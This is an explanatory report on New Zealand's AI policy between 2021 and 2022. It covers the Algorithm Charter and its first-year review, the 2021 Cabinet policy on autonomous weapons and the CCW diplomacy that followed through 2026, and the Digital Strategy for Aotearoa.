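# New Zealand's AI policy in 2021 and 2022

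## The Algorithm Charter and the review of its first year

Between late 2021 and September 2022, New Zealand's Labour government took four steps on artificial intelligence. It had consultants review the first year of its rules for how public agencies use algorithms, adopted a policy on autonomous weapons, published a national digital strategy, and launched an international project on how online platforms' algorithms affect people. David Clark was minister for both statistics and the digital economy, so he was responsible for the review and the digital strategy. Phil Twyford, the disarmament minister, handled the weapons policy, and Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern launched the platform project.

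The Algorithm Charter was not legislation. New Zealand had no law written for AI, and agencies worked under general statutes. *Unified Guidance Is All You Need* (Bocacao, 2026), a master's thesis on government AI, lists the Official Information Act 1982 and the Privacy Act 2020 among them. Agencies also had to consider the Treaty of Waitangi (te Tiriti o Waitangi), the 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs, whose principles guide government dealings with Māori.

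Labour lost the October 2023 election. A coalition of National, ACT and New Zealand First took office the next month and cut agency budgets. The Public Service Commission concedes in *New Zealand's Fourth Open Government Partnership Plan Self-Assessment Report 2025* (2025) that the cuts affected its open-government programme, which by then included the work on algorithms.

### How the Charter works

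The rules in question are the Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand, a voluntary set of six commitments that public agencies have been able to sign since July 2020. Stats NZ, the national statistics agency, wrote the Charter and looks after it. James Shaw, then minister of statistics, launched it with 21 signatories and called it a world first. That was generous, since Canada's federal government had had a directive on automated decisions in force since 2019. According to the text on data.govt.nz, the government's data website, signatories commit to:

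- explain clearly how algorithms inform their decisions
- embed te ao Māori, the Māori world view, in how they develop and use algorithms, consistent with the principles of the Treaty
- engage with people who have an interest in the algorithms, and consult those whom the algorithms affect
- understand the limits of their data, and identify and manage bias
- peer review algorithms regularly for unintended consequences, to protect privacy, ethics and human rights
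- keep humans in oversight, with a contact point for questions, a channel for challenging or appealing decisions, and an explanation of what the humans do

The Charter contains no technical definition of an algorithm. Its drafters reasoned that a very simple algorithm can do as much good or harm as a very complex one, depending on its purpose and whom it affects. The Charter instead uses a risk matrix, in which the agency itself rates the likelihood and impact of an unintended bad outcome. Together, the two ratings give a low, medium or high risk. According to *NZ Government Use Of Algorithms*, by the law firm Buddle Findlay, the agency must apply the commitments at high risk, should apply them at medium risk, and could apply them at low risk. This approach was meant to spare agencies from applying six commitments to every routine business rule. Stats NZ warned ministers before the launch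 that some agencies and members of the public would probably want something more specific.

Signing is optional because several agencies, some of them heavy users of data, objected during consultation. They argued that they already had policies fitted to their own algorithms, and that the burden of adding a general charter would outweigh the benefit. Stats NZ followed the example of a 2018 charter on accessible information, which had kept its commitments strong and made joining voluntary.

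One signatory, the Ministry of Justice, lists three algorithms on its page *The Algorithm Charter*, all in the unit that collects fines and other court debts. The Task Generator scores the thousands of files that arrive each day and assigns tasks to registry officers and bailiffs in order of priority. The second, in use since 2016, produces a daily list of debtors eligible for an attachment order, which makes an employer or the benefits office pay part of a person's wages or benefit to the ministry. The third helps to find debtors who have moved. The ministry sends their names to two other departments and a credit reporting agency, whose matching software looks for newer contact details. In some cases a letter then goes out automatically.

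For each of the three algorithms, the ministry gives the purpose, the data, who uses the result, and a risk rating from the matrix. None uses machine learning, and few people would call them AI. But one leads to deductions from people's pay, which is a fair argument for not basing the charter's scope on a particular technique.

### What the reviewers could and could not examine

The Charter came with a promise of a review after twelve months, and Stats NZ hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to do it. Taylor Fry's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* is dated 20 December 2021, when the Charter had 27 signatories, covering more than half of government departments. Two consultants, Dan Stoner and Callum Sleigh, interviewed officials at the 14 agencies they thought most likely to have high-risk algorithms, as well as ten outside experts, for about an hour each. Questionnaires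 went to signatories that made little use of algorithms and to 18 agencies that had not signed, though the report gives no response rates. The reviewers also read internal policies and comparable frameworks from Australia, Britain and Canada.

Stats NZ excluded four matters from the review: the text of the Charter, its voluntary nature, its restriction to the public sector, and any evaluation of outcomes or value for money. Taylor Fry therefore could not weigh voluntary rules against compulsory ones or establish whether anyone had received a fairer decision because of the Charter. It did not test individual algorithms, and most of its evidence came from agencies' descriptions of themselves. There were no compliance records to consult, because nobody monitors signatories and the Charter has "no enforcement mechanisms or sanctions", according to the terms of reference.

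Stats NZ commissioned the review, wrote the Charter and was one of the 14 agencies. Taylor Fry had earlier carried out the New Zealand Police's stocktake of algorithms, and in the review it cites that stocktake as an example of progress without mentioning its own role. These ties are a reason to discount the review's praise somewhat, but its criticisms less so, because they came largely from agencies that liked the Charter and had no reason to invent problems.

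### What they found

Support for the charter was nearly universal. One expert criticised its vague wording and lack of accountability, but most people saw value in a commitment shared across government agencies. It helped with public perception, and data teams said it gave them standing to raise concerns with executives early in a project.

Signatories spent most of the first year listing their algorithms and rating the risks, and some published the results. Taylor Fry judged that most of the published lists would not have existed without the Charter. Some agencies began asking software vendors harder questions about whether a person could interpret a model's output. Some chose a simpler, less accurate model over a complex one to make human oversight easier, one of the most concrete effects on algorithms that the review describes. Few had gone on to apply the commitments to specific algorithms,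 and work on bias had hardly begun. Agencies lacked people who could measure bias, and would still have to decide how much bias, and of what kind, to accept once they had measured it.

It is uncertain how much of even this the Charter caused. Several other government frameworks on privacy and data ethics appeared around the same time, and Taylor Fry says it could not always tell whether a change would have happened without the Charter.

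Because the charter did not define "algorithm", agencies had to decide which of their processes it covered, and some had hundreds. It was unclear whether a business rule counted, or a collection of them, or a model that shaped funding policy but was never applied to individual cases. Taylor Fry still advised against a definition, since any wording might leave out some algorithms, and asked for more examples of what the charter did and did not cover.

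Most agencies thought the risk matrix was simplistic, and those doing more sophisticated work found it less useful. Some ignored it and used internal tools instead. Others worried that it was easy to game, because the agency that wants to use an algorithm also rates its risk. When agencies compared case studies, some thought a colleague had underrated the risk of a key algorithm. The matrix also covers only direct effects on people, so an algorithm that guides wider social policy can be rated low risk, as can one at the Department of Conservation that affects wildlife.

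Agencies had particular difficulty with the Treaty commitment. They accepted it, and many already had internal Māori reference groups, but most could not say what it required of a given algorithm beyond consultation. Few experts work on Māori data, and agencies kept calling on the same people, often without paying them. Because each agency ran its own consultation, the experts probably answered the same questions repeatedly. The Charter also leaves aside Māori data sovereignty, the principle that Māori should govern data about Māori, as too complex to cover. Taylor Fry doubted that anyone could separate the Charter from data sovereignty in practice, and concluded that agencies' uncertainty about data sovereignty was holding back the Charter.

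Nobody was in charge of compliance, which was not formally part of Stats NZ's role, so agencies interpreted the commitments alone. Experts also pointed out that people had very little recourse against a decision informed by an algorithm, and no equivalent of the Privacy Commissioner, who takes complaints about personal information. Yet the charter's signatories promise a channel for appeal. Bocacao takes a more favourable view of the general law, arguing that existing statutes are fit for purpose in principle and that the problem is putting them into practice.

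The review also had to assess whether the Charter stifled innovation. No agency reported that it had, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, for two reasons. The first, which Taylor Fry itself gives, is that most signatories had only just started, and the expensive work on particular algorithms lay ahead. The second is that agencies expecting high costs may have stayed out of the voluntary scheme, in which case asking its members would understate the costs. Taylor Fry interviewed one sophisticated user of algorithms that had declined to sign, chiefly because it feared it could not find the resources to comply. Taylor Fry suspected that this agency had misread some commitments and overestimated the effort, but also thought it better placed than most to judge. The review does not name the agency, but it was almost certainly the New Zealand Customs Service, the only one of the 14 interviewed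 agencies missing from the published lists of signatories.

### A slow response

Taylor Fry made 24 suggestions and scored each from 1 to 5 for importance and for ease, where 5 meant most important or easiest. A community of practice, in which agencies could share examples and problems, got 5 for importance and 4 for ease. A public register of algorithms got 4 and 2. An oversight body got 4 and 1, and the only other suggestion to get 1 for ease was a system of non-binding audits. Taylor Fry calls the scores subjective, but they matched what happened later fairly well.

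Stats NZ briefed Clark on the review on 27 July 2022, seven months after the review's date, in a paper with its priority marked "L". The review was published within days. On 4 August a member of the public asked for any action plan, work plan or implementation plan that Stats NZ had prepared in response. Stats NZ refused the request on 1 September, in *Official Information Act request* (2022), on the ground that the information did not exist or could not be found with reasonable efforts. With the letter it released the briefing, partly blacked out, in which it supported the review's findings and said it was working out a "phased approach".

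The same letter explains a second delay. In September 2021 Stats NZ had told Clark it was assessing its own algorithms against the Charter and planned to publish the results early in 2022. The workshop to find solutions was cancelled because of a COVID-19 lockdown, and other work took priority. The project had only recently resumed, so Stats NZ, which wrote the Charter, was about as far along as the other signatories.

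The briefing is also more positive than the review. Taylor Fry had written that the Charter at least partly influenced changes in practice, but Stats NZ told the minister that the changes came about as a result of it. The government then repeated the stronger wording in its public commitments.

RNZ's *Government's algorithm charter 'okay, could do better'* (2022), a report by the public broadcaster on 18 September, noted that the plan was missing and that hardly anyone had publicised the review. New Zealand did not set dates until that December, in its action plan for the Open Government Partnership, an international body whose member governments make commitments on transparency and accept independent assessment. Open Government Partnership's *Transparency and Accountability of Government Algorithm Use* lists deadlines of June 2023 for a community of practice, December 2023 for an implementation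 plan, and December 2024 for tools and guidance, and rates the ambition of the commitment as low.

The community of practice first met on 1 June 2023. Stats NZ published the implementation plan in December 2023, two years after the review and a month after the change of government. According to Buddle Findlay, the plan put guidance first, then transparency and public engagement, and stricter oversight last. This is roughly the order of Taylor Fry's ease scores. Open Government Partnership's *Results Report* (2025) attributes the later shortfall to a lack of resources, which limited consultation on the plan and the implementation of some recommendations.

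### The impact assessment toolkit

The main product of the first phase, a toolkit for algorithm impact assessments, also came out in December 2023. In such an assessment, an agency answers a structured set of questions about an algorithm's risks and benefits before using it. The toolkit is available on data.govt.nz and has four documents. An agency starts with a short threshold questionnaire. If the answers indicate a higher risk, it completes the full assessment, which has 40 open-ended questions on how the algorithm works, who governs it, what could go wrong and what would reduce the risk. A user guide of almost 80 pages explains the questions with case studies, and the agency uses a report template to summarise the risks for the decision-maker.

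The toolkit addresses the complaint about the matrix fairly well, because an agency now has to give reasons instead of just picking a box. It also gives practical advice on bias and on partnership with Māori. The OECD added it to its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI in 2024. But agencies do not have to use it, and in June 2025 Stats NZ told the Open Government Partnership's assessor that it knew of no agency that had published a completed assessment. Agencies may have completed some privately, but the Charter's stated aim was public confidence, and outsiders have no way of knowing whether they did.

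*Re-Engineering New Zealand Government Guidance for Trustworthy AI System Delivery*, a 2026 white paper by Bocacao, Knott and Lensen, compares the Charter with Canada's directive. The directive requires departments to publish their impact assessments on a federal website. It specifies what counts as a sufficient explanation of a decision, which levels of impact require peer review and how qualified the reviewers must be, and it lets low-impact systems run without direct human involvement. The Charter goes further in other respects, since Canada requires engagement with affected communities only when an assessment shows the need and does not require an indigenous perspective. Canada has reviewed its directive four times, twice since ChatGPT appeared.

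### Where the proposals stood in 2026

The white paper also contains the fullest public account of what happened to Taylor Fry's suggestions, in a chapter called *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework*. It is one person's assessment. Johniel Bocacao, the lead author, worked at the Accident Compensation Corporation, a signatory to the charter, while studying at Victoria University of Wellington, where the two co-authors supervised the thesis behind the paper. The progress table is dated January 2025, which is almost certainly a mistake for January 2026, since the chapter mentions a web search from December 2025 and describes the toolkit as two years old.

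Bocacao sorts the suggestions into seven groups and counts two as complete, two as moving mainly through the efforts of others, and three as showing no public evidence of progress. Beside Taylor Fry's scores for the main proposal in each group, the results look like this:

| Proposal | Importance | Ease | Position in early 2026, according to Bocacao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community of practice | 5 | 4 | Meets quarterly |
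| More detailed risk assessment tool | 3 | 3 | Toolkit published in December 2023 |
| Detailed guide to measuring bias | 5 | 2 | Exists for older machine learning, not for generative AI |
| Guidance on partnership, written with Māori data experts | 4 | 2 | A Māori organisation produced its own model |
| New forms of citizen participation | 4 | 2 | No public evidence of progress |
| Public register of algorithms | 4 | 2 | Promised by 2027 |
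| Oversight body | 4 | 1 | No public evidence that anyone considered it |

The agencies in charge completed every item in this table that Taylor Fry scored 3 or more for ease, and none that it scored lower. An item's importance made no visible difference to whether they completed it.

Bocacao attributes the promise of a register to the Government Chief Digital Officer, the official who leads the state's digital work, but cites no document, and no official announcement has been found to confirm it. The promised register is also for AI, so it might well leave out programs like the Ministry of Justice's three. Legal and technical researchers had already recommended a register in 2019, before the review. Voluntary disclosure has remained limited. Bocacao searched the signatories' websites in December 2025 and found only one agency-wide list, the Ministry of Justice's. That may be a slight undercount,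 as the police had published their consultants' stocktake in 2021.

The Charter remains in place. When the business ministry explained in the national AI strategy of July 2025 how it had used AI to help write the document, it mentioned that it had signed the Charter. Newer guidance on generative AI was developed separately, and Bocacao argues that agencies now have to work through two overlapping sets of advice. The white paper proposes merging them by moving the Charter's values into an existing policy on respectful data use and its technical content into a new manual. Te Kāhui Raraunga, the Māori organisation behind the model in the table, wants the Charter urgently overhauled to match that model.

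The charter had 29 signatories by July 2023 and the same number in June 2026. Customs was not among them. The official page still carried a notice that Stats NZ was "now commencing work" on the review's findings.

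## The 2021 policy on autonomous weapons

While Taylor Fry was finishing its review of the Charter, Phil Twyford, the disarmament minister, was settling New Zealand's position on autonomous weapon systems. Once activated, these weapons can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Governments had been discussing them for eight years in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The CCW's members decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

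### How New Zealand arrived at a position

New Zealand had no policy on autonomous weapons for most of those eight years. Officials were "in listening mode", according to Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, and successive foreign ministers could not decide whether to support new international law. A coalition of 11 non-governmental organisations, the New Zealand branch of the international Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, pressed them throughout.

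Twyford took up the issue of autonomous weapons in 2021. He talked to New Zealand's main allies, gave speeches at universities, spoke at an expert symposium in April and hosted a discussion at parliament in August. When the Delta variant of COVID-19 arrived, the consultation moved online, with webinars and a session for young people. In September the campaign delivered a petition to parliament asking for a treaty and a domestic law.

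The Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade also commissioned the polling company Colmar Brunton to survey 2,000 people. The survey found that 72% opposed the use of autonomous weapons in war, including 81% of women and 62% of men. Opponents outnumbered supporters in every age, ethnic, regional, income and education group. One of the opponents' main concerns was that such weapons cross a moral line. The 72% figure refers to autonomous weapons in general, so it fits a broad ban better than the narrower one Cabinet later chose.

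Winning public support was easier than persuading the foreign and defence ministries. An August 2021 article in The Conversation noted that New Zealand was not among the 30 states that had called for a ban, and gave two reasons for its caution. The United States and Australia were investing heavily in military AI and robotics, and wanted systems that let allied forces coordinate on the battlefield. If New Zealand campaigned against such systems, its forces might be shut out of joint exercises. The other reason was commercial, since local work on computer vision, robotics and swarms of machines could end up in weapons. The article judged it unlikely that the ministries would risk a dispute with partners. Three months later they had accepted a policy, and its wording shows how Twyford persuaded them.

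### The Cabinet minute

The Cabinet External Relations and Security Committee, chaired by Jacinda Ardern, agreed the policy on 16 November 2021. The two-page minute, New Zealand Cabinet's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), starts with four points that ministers "noted". The points include the definition given above and that autonomy is a matter of degree, from "existing acceptable systems" to future ones that would operate completely outside human control. Ministers also noted that some autonomous weapons offer potential military benefits and that New Zealand's close military partners were pursuing them. Finally, they noted that unregulated systems would carry serious legal, ethical and security risks.

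The definition therefore includes weapons that ministers already found acceptable, so the policy does not ban everything that fits the definition.

Nine clauses set out what New Zealand would do:

- **5.1** There is an urgent need for new rules and limits, partly so that militaries can realise the benefits of these weapons.
- **5.2** New Zealand will argue for a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it. It will also support interim steps such as guidelines, declarations or norms, "without prejudice" to binding rules later.
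- **5.3** Weapons at different points on the spectrum of autonomy may need different controls.
- **5.4** New Zealand will seek an express ban on systems "not sufficiently predictable or controllable to meet legal or ethical requirements".
- **5.5** It will seek controls on all other systems, to keep sufficient human control or oversight throughout a weapon's life.
- **5.6** It will support stronger weapons reviews, the legal checks that states are supposed to make on new weapons.
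- **5.7** It will press for an ambitious mandate for the CCW's expert group at the conference due that December.
- **5.8** It will stay open to other ways of making progress.
- **5.9** It will seek a leading role in a coalition of states, experts and civil society, inside the CCW or in "any other credible fora that emerge".

The reason clause 5.1 gives for arms control sounds odd but is coherent, because a defence force can buy a weapon with more confidence if it knows the weapon is lawful. The policy is an instruction to diplomats, and none of its clauses restricts what the New Zealand Defence Force may buy or use.

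Diplomats call the combination of 5.4 and 5.5 a two-tier approach because it bans some systems and regulates the rest. The word "sufficiently" causes most of the difficulty, since the minute does not define it. The minute also does not specify the ethical requirements. The legal requirements come mainly from international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and not to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain.

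Three hypothetical weapons illustrate how the policy might apply. They are illustrations only, and no official has ruled on them.

- A warship has a gun that shoots down incoming missiles. An officer switches it on when an attack is likely, it fires only at fast objects within a short range, and the officer can switch it off. It is an autonomous weapon, because nobody approves each shot. New Zealand would permit it, with controls on when crews may use it.
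- A swarm of drones hunts for enemy vehicles in a city, revises its own targeting rules as it goes, and has no link to an operator. Nobody could say in advance what it would hit. New Zealand would ban it.
- A sentry gun on a closed military border detects armed people and fires at them, while an operator watches and can intervene. If it cannot recognise someone who is surrendering, it fails the legal test and New Zealand would ban it. If it can, and behaves reliably, it might need only controls, unless ministers decided that a machine choosing a person to kill is unethical however well it works.

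Twyford announced the policy on 30 November. In the full text, which Inside Government carried, he called it "abhorrent" to delegate the decision to take a human life to machines. He also answered both worries in The Conversation's article, promising that New Zealand would maintain "interoperability with key defence partners", meaning its forces' ability to operate alongside theirs, and that the technology sector could still pursue peaceful uses of AI.

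Cabinet agreed to seek a ban on autonomous weapons that people cannot adequately predict or control, and rules for other autonomous weapons. Coverage concentrated on the ban. RNZ's *Government keen to play lead role in banning and regulating killer robots* (2021) mentions both parts of the policy in its headline but opens with a treaty "banning the use of killer robots". Human Rights Watch likewise welcomed a "decision to commit to a ban".

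### The campaign's objections

The New Zealand campaign praised Twyford, in its statement *NZ Killer Robots Policy Welcome At Critical Juncture*, for getting the whole of government and the technology industry to agree on a principled position. It then raised three objections.

The most serious disagreement was about weapons that target people. The campaign wanted to ban all of them, including those that a human can control, because it believes it is inherently wrong for software to select a person for attack. This rule would make the sentry gun illegal however accurate it was. Twyford's announcement does not reply to this argument directly, and his remark about delegating the decision to take a life is closer to the campaign's position than to Cabinet's. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the government explained that it opposed a "blanket ban" because weapons that meet legal and ethical requirements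 may have legitimate military benefits, and because a total ban would not gain broad support. These are good reasons to oppose a total ban, but the campaign had not asked for one. It accepted regulation for systems that remain under meaningful human control and do not target people, so its proposal would still have allowed the warship's gun.

The campaign also objected to the interim steps in clause 5.2, fearing that states wanting these weapons would promote voluntary declarations to delay a treaty. The policy addresses this concern with the phrase "without prejudice", which means that New Zealand would not accept a declaration as a substitute for a treaty, but this does not bind other governments.

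The third objection was that the policy contained no domestic law. The campaign argued that a treaty would take years, while parliament could legislate immediately. Human Rights Watch thought a national law would also strengthen the emerging international norm. Twyford's announcement dealt only with international law, and his reference to interoperability suggests that a domestic ban was unattractive because it would bind New Zealand's forces but not those of its partners. *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's current page, still mentions no domestic legislation.

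### Stalemate in Geneva and a working group at home

The policy's first test came within weeks, at the CCW's review conference in December 2021. The conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty and only gave the expert group more days of discussion in 2022. Human Rights Watch (2022) blamed the consensus rule, the absence of deadlines, the lack of a common purpose and threats to inclusivity. It had already advised New Zealand to seek a treaty outside the CCW. States had negotiated the bans on landmines and cluster munitions in stand-alone talks, and the nuclear ban treaty through the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

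New Zealand continued to work through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In a working paper published by the United Nations (2022), it joined 22 other delegations in asking the expert group to recognise the central role of humans in the use of force.

The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade set up a working group in 2022 to work out the details Cabinet had left open. According to the ministry, the group included officials from the ministry, the defence organisations and the police, along with eight outsiders, among them Alistair Knott, who co-wrote the white paper on the Algorithm Charter. It was to meet online for one day, four times a year, under an initial twelve-month mandate.

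The ministry suspended the group in 2024, according to RNZ's *Killer robot advisory group shut down at 'critical time'* (2024). The ministry told members that it lacked resources, but acknowledged to RNZ that the only financial costs were small payments to the outside experts. Todd McClay, the associate foreign minister, instead blamed slow international progress. Staff time may have been the constraint, though neither McClay nor the ministry said so. Tom Gregory of the University of Auckland, a member, said that the ministry had been silent for months beforehand. He wanted the group to consider whether New Zealand's forces should serve alongside militaries with autonomous weapons, the question the 2021 policy had handled most cautiously. Both McClay and the ministry called the suspension a pause and said that their priorities had not changed. The ministry's page still lists the group as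 paused.

### The policy under the new government

Ministers in the coalition that replaced Labour reconfirmed the policy in January 2024, RNZ reported in *New Zealand continues to call for ban on war robots* (2024). The briefing they received beforehand stressed the need to preserve access to technology relevant to national security and to interoperability with partners. It also listed speed, accuracy and battlefield awareness among the advantages of AI, and called for human oversight.

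The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *New Zealand submission to the Secretary-General of the United Nations* (May 2024) gives the fullest statement of the reasons for the policy. New Zealand argued that humanitarian law applies to every weapon but is hard to apply to autonomous ones, disagreeing with governments that think existing law is enough. A fighter can suddenly be wounded or surrender, and recognising this takes judgement. Deciding whether civilian harm is proportionate means weighing present and future events, and officials doubted that anyone could turn this into instructions for a machine. It is also unclear who would answer for an unlawful attack. National weapons reviews do not solve these problems, because they have no common standards and states need not share the results.

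The submission also restates the proposed ban with a small change. In 2021 the ban covered weapons too unpredictable or uncontrollable to meet "legal or ethical" requirements. The 2024 version covers weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law "and fail to meet relevant ethical requirements". Under a literal reading, a weapon would now have to fail both tests, so a lawful but unethical one would not be banned. This is probably loose drafting, since the submission states elsewhere that both should be given weight. But in its 2024 statements in Geneva, the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade also defined the ban by humanitarian law and treated ethics separately. A ban defined this way adds less than it seems to, because a weapon that cannot comply with the law is already unlawful to use. Its value would be in naming such weapons explicitly, so that each state could no longer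 decide privately, in its own review, whether a weapon can comply.

In early 2024, New Zealand also took one of the interim steps that had worried the campaign by endorsing the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a US-led set of voluntary commitments. The government describes this as a step towards binding rules. In a 2025 submission on military AI more broadly, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade wrote that the Defence Force intended to pursue AI to improve its operations and stay interoperable with its partners.

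The new government did not fill Twyford's old job. McClay took on the work as associate foreign minister. It was the second time a National-led government had downgraded the disarmament portfolio since its creation in the 1980s. Pennington (2025), a New Zealand reporter, collected the complaints that followed. Toby Walsh, an Australian professor who sits on an international commission on military AI, described New Zealand as "less and less engaged". It had sent one person to two international summits on the subject, while Australia had sent half a dozen, and it had not endorsed the outcome of either, although its closest intelligence partners had. Twyford, by then in opposition, saw no evidence that the government was prioritising the issue. McClay answered that New Zealand was concentrating on the UN and the American declaration. Pennington also reported that the Defence Force was helping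 the US Army test AI-assisted targeting from satellites that month.

### New Zealand's record at the UN

The diplomatic record supports McClay more than his critics. In December 2023 New Zealand co-sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed with 152 votes in favour, according to the international campaign Stop Killer Robots (2024). It also sponsored the assembly's 2024 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In October 2025 it told the assembly that it was "pleased to be a main sponsor" of that year's text (New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, *2025 UNGA First Committee Cluster statement*, 2025). Stop Killer Robots counted 156 states in favour of the 2025 text.

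These resolutions do not oblige any state to negotiate. The draft of the 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), asked CCW members to finish a set of elements for an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The expert group had been drafting these elements since 2024, and its draft followed the two-tier approach. In a November 2025 paper published by the United Nations (2025), New Zealand and 41 other CCW members said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft.

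The paper called for "an instrument" without specifying that it be binding, which helps to explain why so many states signed. France and Germany were among them. A year later, Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting, listed both among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. By September 2026, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states in favour of negotiating from the draft. Seventy of them were CCW members, a majority of the membership.

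New Zealand then went further than most of that majority. In October 2026 it joined Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Panama in formally proposing a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, as Løvold (2026) describes in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. The seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a finished draft by the end of that year, and left the actual bans and restrictions to the negotiators. New Zealand had promised in clause 5.9 to play a leading role in a coalition, and it did so under a government that had no disarmament minister.

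### The conference of November 2026

The CCW's next review conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Løvold (2026) noted in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries had just voted for another General Assembly resolution. Peru's ambassador, who chaired the relevant committee, proposed a rival timetable of 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028. A clear majority at the conference backed this two-year plan, while about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline that New Zealand wanted.

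Midway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. New Zealand was almost certainly one of the 98, because it had put its name to a proposal for such an instrument.

The majority could not overcome the consensus rule. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened. On Friday delegates were discussing a "framework protocol", which became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3:30. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without deciding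 whether it would be legally binding.

Journalists described this result differently. Reuters, in The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), reported an agreement to hold talks, while Bot Mutiny reported in its headline that the talks had collapsed. Both descriptions are defensible, because states agreed to work on a text, with 2028 as the target, but did not agree that it would be law. The result was closer to a defeat for New Zealand, because the binding force in clause 5.2 is now optional and the text is not guaranteed to include the ban and controls in clauses 5.4 and 5.5.

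This was also the outcome the local campaign had feared in 2021. Several states argued for a non-binding agreement instead of a treaty, and the United States had proposed taking five years to settle a mandate. There is no evidence that New Zealand made this outcome more likely by endorsing the American declaration, and its diplomats had asked for a binding text within a year. But Russia and the United States can still veto any later move to binding rules within the CCW. Løvold concluded that states wanting such rules would have to pursue them elsewhere, as Human Rights Watch had urged five years earlier. Clause 5.8 of the Cabinet minute already allows New Zealand to do so.

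## The Digital Strategy for Aotearoa

David Clark released the Digital Strategy for Aotearoa (the Māori name for New Zealand) with an action plan on 14 September 2022, as FST Media reported. The 47-page strategy covered rural broadband, cyber security, small-business software and many other topics.

Ardern had asked for a strategy in November 2020, when she created Clark's digital economy portfolio. Officials published a discussion document in October 2021 and consulted for six weeks, mostly online because of COVID-19. More than 320 people attended 10 online meetings, two of them for iwi (tribal) leaders and Māori innovators. The government also received over 100 written submissions.

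### How the parts fitted together

*The Digital Strategy for Aotearoa* (New Zealand Government, 2022) sets out a vision for 2032 under three themes: trust (Mahi Tika), inclusion (Mahi Tahi) and growth (Mahi Ake). Each theme has two or three goals and three measures of success. Some measures can be checked, such as a digital sector that employs more than 10% of the workforce, but others are closer to aspirations, such as "All New Zealanders feel safe and supported online". Agencies had 12 to 18 months to work out how to collect data for the measures.

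The New Zealand Government's *2022–23 Action Plan for the Digital Strategy for Aotearoa* (2022) lists 11 flagship initiatives and assigns each a lead agency and tasks for 2022. The plan looks five years ahead, and the government promised to update it every year.

Digital identity shows how this was meant to work. Under the trust theme, one goal is for organisations to use technology and data in fair, culturally appropriate and trustworthy ways, and one measure is that everyone can use a verified digital identity if they choose to. The matching flagship was a law creating an opt-in set of rules for companies that verify who people are online. The Department of Internal Affairs was responsible for it and was meant to get the bill through parliament in 2022, but parliament passed it in April 2023.

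The same goal covers algorithms, but none of the nine measures concerns whether they are fair. The strategy lists the Algorithm Charter as a key initiative under trust, but the Charter was not a flagship and the action plan does not mention it.

### What the documents promised on AI

Clark's foreword asks what it would mean to be "the first country to embrace the ethical deployment of Artificial Intelligence". What follows is much more modest. The strategy lists these as "opportunities in the next few years":

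- advancing an AI strategy for the country with the AI Forum, an industry body (the item appears under both trust and growth, though only the first mentions the Forum)
- making the Charter operational across the public sector, and looking at wider uptake
- raising awareness of the value of new technologies, including AI

The action plan adds two "initial steps": building data ethics skills in the public sector, and exploring the merits of a Centre for Data Ethics and AI. The centre appears on the roadmap for 2025, where the New Zealand Government marked it "not yet funded or committed into work programme".

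The government did not quite promise an AI strategy. It set no date for one, named no lead agency and left it out of the action plan. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) was the likely author, since it had already worked with the AI Forum on "cornerstones" for a strategy. *Approval of the Digital Strategy for Aotearoa and its first Action Plan* (Office of the Minister for the Digital Economy and Communications, 2022), the paper Clark took to Cabinet that June, listed data ethics and AI among areas with no dedicated resources. Rural connectivity, by comparison, got an extra $60 million.

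AI was therefore a very small part of the strategy. None of the flagships was about AI, and the closest was the Christchurch Call, the pledge against extremist content online, whose work programme included platforms' algorithms. Clark had some excuse for not discussing chatbots, since the strategy was not meant to focus on particular technologies and ChatGPT came out eleven weeks after the launch. That does not excuse leaving out the criticisms in Taylor Fry's review of the Charter, which had been public for about six weeks. The strategy's page on the Charter calls it a "catalyst for improved practice" and mentions none of them.

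### Old projects under a new heading

Eight days after the strategy's release, Kim Connolly-Stone, policy lead at the telecommunications industry forum TCF, called it "a nice framework with some good goals" in TCF's *The Digital Strategy for Aotearoa* (2022). But she wrote that many of the actions were existing government work in new categories, mostly because there was so little funding to carry out the strategy.

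Telecommunications companies had an interest in public spending on connectivity, but the documents support what she said. The cyber security strategy and the Christchurch Call both dated from 2019, and the digital identity bill had been in parliament for a year. Clark's own Cabinet paper describes the plan as a set of initiatives "that already have resourcing available". Some initiatives were new, such as a grant for innovation outside research and development, which opened that month.

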